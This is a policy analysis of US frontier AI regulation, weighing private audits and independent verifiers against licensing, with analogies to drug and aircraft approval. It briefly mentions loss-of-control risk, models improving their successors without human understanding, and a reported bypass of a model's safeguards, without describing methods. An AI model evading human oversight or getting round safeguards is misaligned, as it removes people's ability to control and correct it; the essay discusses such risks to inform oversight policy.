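Model-based thresholds are hard to avoid entirely. The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by revenue and spending but still uses 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but criticizes it for letting officials raise that figure but not lower it. Better training methods could let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

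### Why use private verifiers instead of an agency

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that private bodies could pay more than government does, buy computing power faster and adopt new tools sooner. He expects audits to become continuous, with AI doing part of the checking, and doubts that an agency would invent such methods. He also thinks foreign governments would trust a private body more than a US government agency, which could spare American companies some duplicate regulation abroad.

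Hadfield argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. Congress could give CAISI more money to run tests, but Hadfield wants a market that draws money and talent into developing the science needed to answer that question.

Ball's 2025 paper also argues that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens could all lobby a central AI regulator. They might ask it to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Competing verifiers with a narrow mandate would give them no single target. The commission that licenses the verifiers would still be a target, which is one reason Ball wants to keep its powers narrow.

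The evidence that agencies can't do the job is mixed. Ball's best example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. It has old computer systems and too little money despite support from both parties. In 2025 he conceded that the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able experts, and he didn't count recruitment as a problem specific to government. By June 2026 he was stressing salaries. In between, senior officials fired CAISI's new head within days, which is a stronger argument for independence from politicians than for higher pay. Private verifiers would also have to compete for staff with the well-paying AI companies they audit.

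### Would clear duties prevent improvised state control?

When Ball wrote his June essay, the federal government had just restricted the release of two leading models. Ball called this de facto licensing without known requirements. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that officials would refuse every request for a general release because they didn't know what would make a model safe enough.

Ball says the administration had to act without a standard or much expertise because government prepared too late. For three years, he says, people in AI policy had wanted government to understand the risks early so that it wouldn't overreact when they appeared, but some officials and their allies dismissed the warnings. He compares AI with the cryptocurrency industry, where even most committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private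 AI Governance'*, shares the hope that guardrails shaped by the market could make heavy-handed intervention unnecessary.

Some historical evidence supports acting early. Brundage and colleagues note that US drug approval became mandatory after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. They hope audits can improve AI safety without a disaster forcing the change.

A compliance audit probably would not have changed much in June. Officials were worried about what the models could do, and a report that Anthropic had followed its own framework would not have shown whether the framework was good enough. A verifier's judgment on that question would have been more useful, and Hadfield presents IVOs as the neutral referee that was missing from the dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5.

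Officials could still have rejected the verifier's judgment and stepped in. A law that limits their powers would restrain them more reliably than an audit. The FRONTIER Act would do this by making its suspension procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could pass that limit without requiring audits, but members worried about AI risk might refuse to vote for the limit alone.

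### When the certificate is no longer optional

In the same June essay, Ball acknowledges that governments could require the largest labs to get certificates "in order to participate in the AI field". That would be a license, because the government would decide which companies could operate. Like a bank's license, it would apply to the company, so a certified developer could release new models without asking each time. But a developer that lost its certificate would have to stop all its AI work.

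Requiring audits would also make the penalty for lax verifiers far more severe. In Ball's optional scheme, a developer whose verifier loses its license becomes easier to sue, but in a compulsory scheme the developer might have to shut down until it found another verifier. The commission could close several companies by acting against one verifier, which is much more power than Ball intended to give it in the 2025 paper.

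Ball considers making audits compulsory, but also offers the safe harbor and government contracts as alternatives. He expects labs to face strong pressure to get certified even if it is optional, because few large corporations would use an uncertified lab's models and the lab would struggle to find insurance. He sees this pressure as an advantage, since labs would work hard to keep their certificates. But if the pressure became strong enough to keep uncertified models off the market, it would be de facto licensing.

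His original bargain is much harder to describe as a license, because a developer that turned it down would remain under today's tort law. But that choice is only worth having while customers still buy from uncertified developers and the risk of lawsuits is bearable.

Fathom now supports mandatory independent verification for the gravest risks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), it says the stakes in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control are too high "to leave participation optional". It would keep verification voluntary for harms to people and property. Fathom relies on the courts to guard against state control. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, an attorney general would have to ask a judge to stop a developer that was breaking the law. Fathom calls this "accountability without handing government a unilateral veto".

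That is a good answer for the draft, because officials would have to persuade a judge, whereas an applicant for a license has to persuade officials. It is a weaker answer for the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later. Freedman and Hadfield's article in support of the bill doesn't mention this power.

AI companies that support outside assessment disagree about whether government should be able to stop a release. According to Fathom, Anthropic wants government to be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role.

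Supporters' comparisons don't always help their case that audits are an alternative to licensing. Freedman and Hadfield liken verification to aircraft testing, drug trials and financial audits. New aircraft designs and drugs need official approval, so two of the three examples come from licensing regimes.

### Checking companies against their own rules

Critics object that a developer can pass a compliance audit by promising very little, and supporters mostly accept this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says auditors can't meaningfully check a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input". It wants other states to set substantive standards for safety frameworks.

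In Hyperdimensional, Ball calls the objection legitimate but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading labs are best placed to try, and that there isn't much time. Verifiers working inside the labs would learn which practices succeed, and within a few years they might agree on better rules. This is a reasonable case for starting with companies' own frameworks, but only if the rules do improve.

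Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, so that weak policies would stand out. Hadfield thinks checking whether a lab kept its word is not enough and wants an "independent crash test of the products themselves", with government deciding how much risk is acceptable.

These remedies all take some control of the standard away from the developer. That doesn't create a license if a bad report is only published, but it brings a compulsory certificate closer to direct government control. Ball says either private bodies or an agency might eventually write the main safety standards, and he is "currently neutral" between them. If an agency wrote the standards for a compulsory certificate, it would control what developers had to do as well as who could approve them. If private bodies wrote them,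 developers might have several standards to choose from, and the government would exercise control mainly by deciding which verifiers to license.

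## The case that audit duties grow into licensing

Critics of mandatory audits expect a yearly audit to grow into a license, though they rarely claim that it already is one. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised a similar worry in May 2026 about a milder plan, under which developers would voluntarily submit models for government testing. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks told President Trump the vetting would act as de facto licensing and that a future administration might easily make it mandatory.

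Three months later, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, made much the same point about the resulting framework, calling it "voluntary" in name only. But that framework grew out of government testing, without any audit law, so it is weak evidence of where an audit law would lead.

The argument about audits has five steps:

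1. The law states a vague duty, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level.
2. The government licenses the auditors, and so shapes what the duty means.
3. Heavy penalties make it too risky to release a model without a clean report.
4. Buyers, insurers and agencies start to demand the report.
5. Lawmakers extend the duty to more companies and more kinds of harm.

Different critics argue for different steps in the path from audits to licensing, and some otherwise like audits. Many also complain that audits favor large firms, which can afford them, or that auditors will lobby for more auditing. Either could be true even if no audit ever became a permit. Readers can check a bill's text to see whether officials could block a release, but they need cost figures to tell whether small firms suffer and lobbying records to tell who is pushing for more audits.

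### A vague duty

Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois act requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist". Somebody will have to decide what a competent AI audit involves. If auditors can't agree, developers will probably ask officials for guidance, and cautious companies may treat that guidance as mandatory.

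In Illinois, though, the vagueness is mostly about how the auditor works, and the developer's own framework still supplies the standard. The federal texts leave more open. The June draft calls for "acceptable levels" of mitigation, and the FRONTIER Act would have an auditor weigh a model's benefits against the risk of catastrophe, so this step is already in the federal bills.

Rules can be even vaguer without a statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Ball's preference for requirements that companies know in advance over improvised control. In its analysis of the June draft, Cato describes that month's export-control order against Anthropic's models as an "informal, ad hoc evaluation process".

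Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, often criticizes AI regulation, but his objection to audits is too narrow to support the argument that they grow into licensing. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) called AI audits "cumbersome and confusing mechanisms" in discussing state rules on algorithmic bias. For frontier models, he wanted Congress to override state law and have CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, oversee safety, with more authority and money if necessary. CAISI is the body that would license auditors under the June draft.

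### Government control of the auditors

The Cato Institute says that licensing auditors "raises concerns about regulatory capture and other issues" common to government licensing schemes. It doesn't explain how these problems would arise, but the June draft suggests one way. Suppose CAISI licensed five IVOs and then revoked the license of one that had passed a controversial model. The other four would see what the director wanted and would probably become stricter without any new rule.

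Another provision would strengthen the government's hold on IVOs. The Cato Institute explains that the draft would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over the models they audit, unless they engaged in willful misconduct. An IVO would then have far more to fear from CAISI than from the victims of a bad model.

Politics could also affect who gets a license. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. An administration that agreed with these critics might license only evaluators it liked, and the next administration might replace them.

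The Cato Institute nevertheless thinks private auditors would restrain government more than they would extend its power. It argues that officials might use unfounded safety claims to block models from "politically disfavored companies", and that a developer could rebut those claims with an independent report. This argument is persuasive only if an IVO can contradict the government without losing its license. The FRONTIER Act would help a little, since it protects an IVO that spotted a problem and recommended an adequate fix. It also would not require the yearly compliance auditor to have a license.

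Both federal texts give the government control over auditors, though the FRONTIER Act does so only for some audits. The Illinois act gives the government no such control. The claim that officials would use this control to favor or punish particular developers is a prediction.

### Penalties that make a clean report necessary

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) includes the June draft's fines of up to $1 million per violation among those pitfalls. In the same article, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime". He says he worries that audits would expose trade secrets and private records, which is a concern about the harm of being audited, not a claim that developers would need permission.

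The fines matter most to the smallest companies covered. Under the draft, each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million, or 73 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. The same fine would be less than 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn (2026) puts at a yearly rate of $65 billion in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. But the fines are for breaches such as shutting an auditor out, not for a bad report.

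The power to suspend models under the FRONTIER Act gives companies a better reason to want a clean report. If an order took all of Anthropic's models off the market for 135 days, the longest an order can last before its first renewal, the company would lose about $24 billion in sales at that rate. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, so a company's lawyers would want to know the IVO's view before a launch. They might advise the company to wait for it even though the bill doesn't require a wait.

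Sacks goes further. Kahn reports that in August he said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". That would be true of a system that required approval, but neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act makes developers queue. The Cato Institute credits the June draft with avoiding "overly prescriptive pre-release vetting regimes".

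Some critics expect weak enforcement instead. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the June draft would be "just words on paper". An understaffed agency might never suspend anything, and developers would soon notice. But the FRONTIER Act's threat of suspension could still work if officials carried it out once against a well-known company.

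### Buyers and insurers who ask for the report

Supporters of audits predict this step at least as confidently as critics do, and they welcome it. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits part of public purchasing, particularly in health and defense. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act compares verification to financial audits, which became "an expected sign of corporate credibility".

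The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, worries in particular about government purchasing. Its *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* criticizes a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. The draft would have the White House budget office enforce "Unbiased AI Principles" in federal contracts. The institute argues that officials would use their buying power to settle contested questions about bias, and that a later administration would use the same tool for different ends.

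The same argument applies to audits. If federal agencies bought only models with a favorable audit report, the government could change what auditors looked for by changing its purchasing rules, without a vote in Congress. US financial regulators similarly wrote private credit ratings into their own rules. However, a developer that lost its federal contracts could still sell to everyone else. Its position would resemble that of an unlicensed company only if hospitals, banks and insurers also required a favorable report.

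The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act put audit duties on developers but don't require customers or insurers to demand a good result. The claim that they will demand one is therefore a prediction, though a plausible one, since insurers in particular have an obvious use for the reports. Their demands might vary enough to leave a developer with alternatives, unlike a rule that all agencies shared.

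### More companies and more kinds of harm

The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes this prediction most directly: "What starts as light touch is already positioned for expansion." It was writing about Blackburn's draft and a White House policy framework from the same month, not the audit bills. Even so, auditing for other harms already has a sponsor. Blackburn's draft includes Federal Trade Commission audits of high-risk systems for viewpoint discrimination, which would bring auditors much closer to judging speech than the Illinois act does.

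The recent history of audit bills gives critics some support. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Illinois legislation "piggybacked" on the California and New York laws before adding an audit. The federal proposal also grew in seven weeks, with the FRONTIER Act adding the power to suspend models and extending audits to some companies that spend heavily on AI but have little more than $50 million in revenue over three years.

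Supporters of audits often cite the $500 million threshold and the expiry date as safeguards against expansion. That argument is reasonable for the June draft, and the threshold still applies in Illinois, but the federal sponsors dropped both safeguards from their next version. The new threshold still excludes ordinary start-ups, and officials could raise it but not lower it. The bill would also stop states from requiring approval of models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

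An expiry date may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. The June draft's ban on state laws would have lapsed along with the audits, so developers that wanted to keep the ban would have had a reason to support renewing the whole package. The Cato Institute worries instead that a change in political mood could end a complex system after three years.

Lawmakers sometimes scale back or delay AI regulation. California and New York both removed audits from their bills before passing them, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Thierer recounts that Colorado legislators delayed their AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions, after the state's governor had asked Congress to override it.

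President Trump is another obstacle. *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry 'out of business'* (Rozen, 2026), published by Reuters on August 7, quotes his interview with Punchbowl News. The article mentions a bill requiring independent security audits, but the quoted remark is about Congress's plans in general. Trump softened this a little in September, accepting a need for some regulation but giving no specifics, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, CBS News, 2026).

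Trump's party and administration are less united. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, wants at least a basic regulatory framework, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said some people involved in the June order had pushed for mandatory testing before Sacks secured a voluntary version. Audit duties look unlikely to expand rapidly under Trump, but critics worry mainly about what a later president would do with powers that already exist.

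Sacks thinks industry self-regulation could lead to the same result. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body in September to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks had already called the idea a "Trojan horse" in August, warning that such a body's standards could become mandatory and disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and modify (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026).

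Using FINRA as the model supports Sacks's case. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can expel them, so membership works much like a license. An AI version could remain voluntary, but only if its founders departed from FINRA's example. Not all free-market writers share Sacks's suspicion of self-regulation. In a Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September "in many ways a positive step".

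### Regulatory capture, or rules that only large firms can afford

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency supposed to regulate it, but Sacks uses the term for a large company's campaign for rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't.

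Sacks repeated the charge when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan in November 2026 that included independent audits and government power to block releases. In a response quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he said the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

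A fixed audit cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's. Thierer makes the same point by quoting a podcast interview with Jennifer Pahlka: "paperwork favors the powerful". Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a partisan newsletter article, calls mandatory audits "a textbook regulatory moat", meaning a barrier that protects established companies from competitors.

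But only companies that must be audited would pay these fixed costs. Most start-ups would not be large frontier developers under the Illinois act or the FRONTIER Act, and neither would a business that adapts a small model to answer its customers' emails. The disadvantage would fall on companies just above the threshold, such as a start-up that earned $20 million a year and spent $700 million a year on AI. A $5 million audit would equal a quarter of its annual revenue, though less than 1 percent of its AI spending.

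Amodei makes a similar defense. Kahn quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain size. Illinois takes this approach. Yet VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and customize. If lawmakers responded by lowering the thresholds, the exemption would cover fewer companies and be a weaker answer to Sacks.

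Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labor rules, although large chains find it easier to comply. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation eliminates competition, but it doesn't show that audits won't become licenses. Kahn in fact defends licensing drivers and inspecting cars.

Much of the public argument is about Anthropic's motives, which are hard to establish and may not matter. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington", along with his concession that the company might be acting from ideology. Whether sincere or cynical, a company could support a rule that harmed its competitors or one that protected the public. Better evidence would be whether companies near the threshold stopped growing, merged with larger ones or gave up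 training frontier models.

Critics on the left fear instead that audits could help big companies by making them look accountable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says audits risk "entrenching power within the tech industry" and distracting from structural remedies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A high revenue threshold would not reassure these critics, because they worry about what the largest companies gain from a favorable report.

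### Audits as a business

Critics who use the phrase "AI-audit industrial complex" complain that auditing could become an industry with an interest in its own growth. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex", the armed forces and arms makers whose combined influence might distort policy. In the AI version, auditors would want more mandatory audits, officials would want more auditors to supervise, and large developers might accept both to look trustworthy.

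Some auditors are already asking for rules. Two audit businesses published articles in response to the White House accord of September 2026, within days of each other in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a "giant loophole" in the accord, and a note above the article discloses that Desai's company sells the kind of assurance the article discusses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) says a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careful auditors from being undercut.

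These articles openly show a commercial interest, but that doesn't mean the auditors are wrong. A competitor that can offer a superficial check at half the price is a problem for careful auditors and for anyone who relies on the report. But the same rules could also keep new auditors out, especially if lawmakers required qualifications that only established firms had.

Auditors also may not be the strongest lobby. The AI Now Institute says the technology industry is taking "a leadership position in the field of AI auditing". OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht, and the largest developers have far more money than the firms that would audit them. Lobbying disclosures and draft amendments would show whether auditors lobbied for a wider duty or merely benefited from it.

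An auditor's incentives also differ from a regulator's. An audit firm is paid whether its report blocks a release or nobody reads it, so it has good reason to lobby for more frequent audits of more companies. It has less reason to want a veto, which would expose it to blame for delaying models and for passing dangerous ones.

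## The case for requiring approval before release

Some people openly advocate licensing. They worry that, under the new audit laws, an auditor could report an alarming finding and the release could still go ahead.

### Audits that nobody has to act on

In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) prefers the June draft's audits to the Illinois ones but warns that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. Courts have been skeptical of agencies that interpret their powers broadly enough to fill such gaps, so Bullock would prefer that Congress write the enforcement power into the law.

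Bullock also points to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that gives few details about its practices. An auditor who held xAI to that document would have little to check.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since an IVO would judge adequacy, but the government could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI wants the government to set the standards, models to pass an evaluation before public release, and a defined procedure for stopping the worst ones. The government would do the evaluations at first because no private market for them exists yet.

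The most direct proposal comes from Third Way, a center-left think tank. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should not be released to the public. He notes that neither federal text requires an official or auditor to decide before launch whether to block a model. An IVO that reports every six months might not reach its verdict until millions of people are already using the model.

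Sexton would give the decision either to CAISI or to licensed IVOs, and doesn't choose between them. CAISI could consult classified intelligence more easily, but the White House could pressure it. IVOs would be further from politicians, but they would depend on fees from the labs. Either arrangement would be a licensing system. Sexton says the aim is not to hand government "a standing veto", but that is hard to reconcile with letting a government agency decide what may be released.

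In the Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose combining audits with licensing. A neutral technical agency such as NIST would set standards, approved auditors would apply them, and a government body would license each frontier model based on the audit. They call this an "emerging consensus" and cite the Illinois act and the June draft. Neither requires a license to release a model, so the consensus covers only audits. But critics who expect audits to lead to licensing can fairly cite this article, in which two supporters of audits also recommend licensing.

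### Which parts of Amodei's plan are audits

Dario Amodei says Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He called for outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fell short, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an unsafe aircraft design from flying.

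*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) extended the idea from releases to what companies do with models internally. Its outline for legislation combines audits with permissions.

Two of its elements are forms of auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would have to test frontier models. Evaluators would also work inside the labs, with roughly the same access as employees, to judge whether safety practices were adequate and operated as described. The third element is a risk assessment that a company would do itself whenever it started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outsiders could then examine that assessment.

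*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that government should be able to stop a commercial release, a training run or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". On its own, this is a power to object, like the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act. It would become a license if companies also had to pass a government test before proceeding. The proposal in Amodei's June essay is closer to a license, since it would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety". He also favors blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, and somebody would have to decide whether the improvements were sufficient.

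The waiting period is harder to classify. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could sell a significantly more capable model to customers but could not use it to improve its future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. A fixed wait does not require permission, because it ends regardless of what officials think of the model. But Amodei would let an agency extend the wait substantially, and an agency that could keep extending it would have a veto over using the model to improve later ones.

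Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This is the median from an uncertain model, based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland supports the audits and the blocking power but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei rejects a pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model for AI research.

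Amodei's plan also reverses Ball's original bargain, in which a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. States could go further than federal law in most areas.

OpenAI's leaders published a memo on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on who would judge the proof.

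### What a drug regulator learns by withholding approval

Supporters of approval often compare AI with medicines. A drug company knows far more about its product than the FDA does, and if it could start selling immediately, it would have little commercial reason to pay for a trial that might uncover a dangerous side effect. Requiring evidence before sale gives the company a strong reason to run the trial.

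*Certified Safe* describes how a drug gets FDA approval. The company first studies dosing and toxicity, then tests the drug on thousands of patients in several phases of trials that the FDA helps design. It submits all the results, and FDA experts take six to ten months to decide. If they have doubts, they can ask for more evidence before the drug goes on general sale.

The poisonous medicine of 1937 shows what can happen when a product doesn't need approval before release. Its maker's laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had died. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

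Thalidomide, a sedative, shows what a regulator can gain by waiting. When its American distributor applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more. Before the company could satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had not predicted these defects, but withholding approval made the company look for more evidence and gave doctors abroad time to discover the harm.

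An AI regulator could use the same leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which officials who were not satisfied by independent tests could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. Most refusals would then delay a release rather than prevent it. An auditor who reports once a year can recommend the same changes, but the developer may already be earning money from the model and has less reason to make them quickly.

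### Software that changes every week

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI. One of their reasons was that the product the regulator would approve is hard to define.

An approved pill remains the same chemical, but a developer might retrain an AI model, loosen its filters or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes could make it more dangerous. If every update needed approval, a developer that updated its model weekly would have 26 newer versions waiting by the end of even a six-month review. If only major changes needed approval, the regulator would have to define "major" in advance, and a series of small changes might add up to a model that nobody had reviewed.

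Unlike drugs, AI models also face people who try to defeat their safeguards, and one of these people may find a new way to do so the day after approval. A drug trial can count side effects, but no evaluator can let volunteers attempt a real biological attack to see how much a model helps. The regulator has to estimate the danger from safer substitute tests.

A drug in a laboratory freezer is also mostly harmless to the public, unlike an unreleased AI model that thieves could steal or the company could misuse. *Certified Safe* therefore takes aircraft certification as its main model and puts the first approval before training:

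1. A developer planning a training run above some large computing threshold applies for authorization, setting out its schedule, expected capabilities and security.
2. While training is under way, the regulator draws up requirements for that particular model, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
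4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its deployment and for monitoring it afterwards.

This handles theft and internal use better than a check at launch would, and it lets the requirements differ between models. But *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them among the scheme's major challenges, and without those the regulator would be approving models largely on judgment.

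*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation as evidence that certification works, with only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. That is an impressive record, though pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit. The figure also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft type the FAA had certified.

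### The Energy Department in Blackburn's draft

Senator Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would bar developers from deploying an AI model if they refused a Department of Energy request for their code, training data, model weights or details of the model's architecture. The department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program, with no new money. This account comes from *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which opposes the bill.

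As described, the ban punishes developers for refusing to cooperate, and a developer that handed everything over would not need a good test result. But officials would gain information they could use to design a stricter test, and Congress could later require a passing result.

FAI's main objection is that the weights might not be safe with the department. A file that fits on a thumb drive can hold the results of billions of dollars of research, and foreign governments badly want it. The department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a site in Kansas City that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons.

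This is a strong argument against sending the weights to the government, because a second copy is another target even if officials guard it as well as the company does. But it is weak against pre-release approval in general, since evaluators could test the model on the developer's own computers. FAI also opposes compulsory testing, and in April it called CAISI's voluntary partnerships with developers "a healthy equilibrium". That equilibrium ended about two months later, when the government used export controls against Anthropic.

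### Would approval take too long?

Sexton concedes that agencies can be slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. Amodei calls for an AI regulator modeled on the FAA in a June essay, but he also complains there that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that AI will overload it.

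Most of the years it takes to get a drug approved are spent on trials, whereas an evaluator can test an AI model without waiting months to see how a patient responds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further, saying that an AI approval scheme would "necessarily" be more agile than older schemes, partly because agencies could write flexible rules. That is too optimistic, because the FDA can write rules too and drug approval still takes years.

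Beier and MacCarthy offer a firmer safeguard, a deadline after which approval would be automatic. They borrow it from American merger law, which requires companies to notify the government of a large merger and normally lets them complete it after a waiting period unless officials intervene. This would stop an agency from blocking a model by ignoring it. But an overworked agency might let dangerous models through without reviewing them, which is a serious risk while CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The FDA's 60-day limit worked in a similar way, and Congress replaced it in 1962 with a longer review and a requirement for actual approval.

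Sexton would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the general public could. They could start fixing weaknesses while the review continued, so the delay would do less harm.

Even a short delay matters to the companies. Lotz quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would be fairer than a voluntary delay, since American rivals would have to wait too. But it would not delay a Chinese developer that released its model outside the United States.

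### Could officials abuse the power?

Supporters answer that officials already have the power and use it without rules. Sexton notes that the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, got no such order. He wants decisions to be public, temporary and reversible where possible. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers he identifies and require protections against political favoritism.

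These limits would help only if officials couldn't bypass them. Beier and MacCarthy warn that a president who kept unrestricted export-control powers could ignore the new licensing law, so Congress would have to apply the same standards to those powers. Otherwise, another office might order a model blocked even after its developer had obtained a license.

Even under a fair procedure, officials would have some discretion, because they would have to decide what counts as an "unacceptable" risk. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable because the science is so immature. Lifland accepts this because otherwise companies that profit from the release would make the same judgments. A critic who trusts officials less than companies could accept every premise of this argument and still reject the license.

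## What an auditor can and cannot verify

Supporters of approval want a bad test result to stop a release, while Ball's original scheme would let a good audit protect a developer from lawsuits. Both plans depend on what auditors can find out. At present, auditors can often determine whether a company followed its own safety framework, and they can partly judge whether that framework is adequate. They can sometimes show that a particular model is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe.

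### Compliance, adequacy and safety

To check compliance, an auditor needs the company's framework, a list of the events it applies to, and records of what the company did. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for biological weapons risks before release. The auditor lists the year's releases, looks for a test report on each, and checks that the test came before the release. If the company released six models and has reports for five, it broke its promise, and a second auditor would reach the same conclusion.

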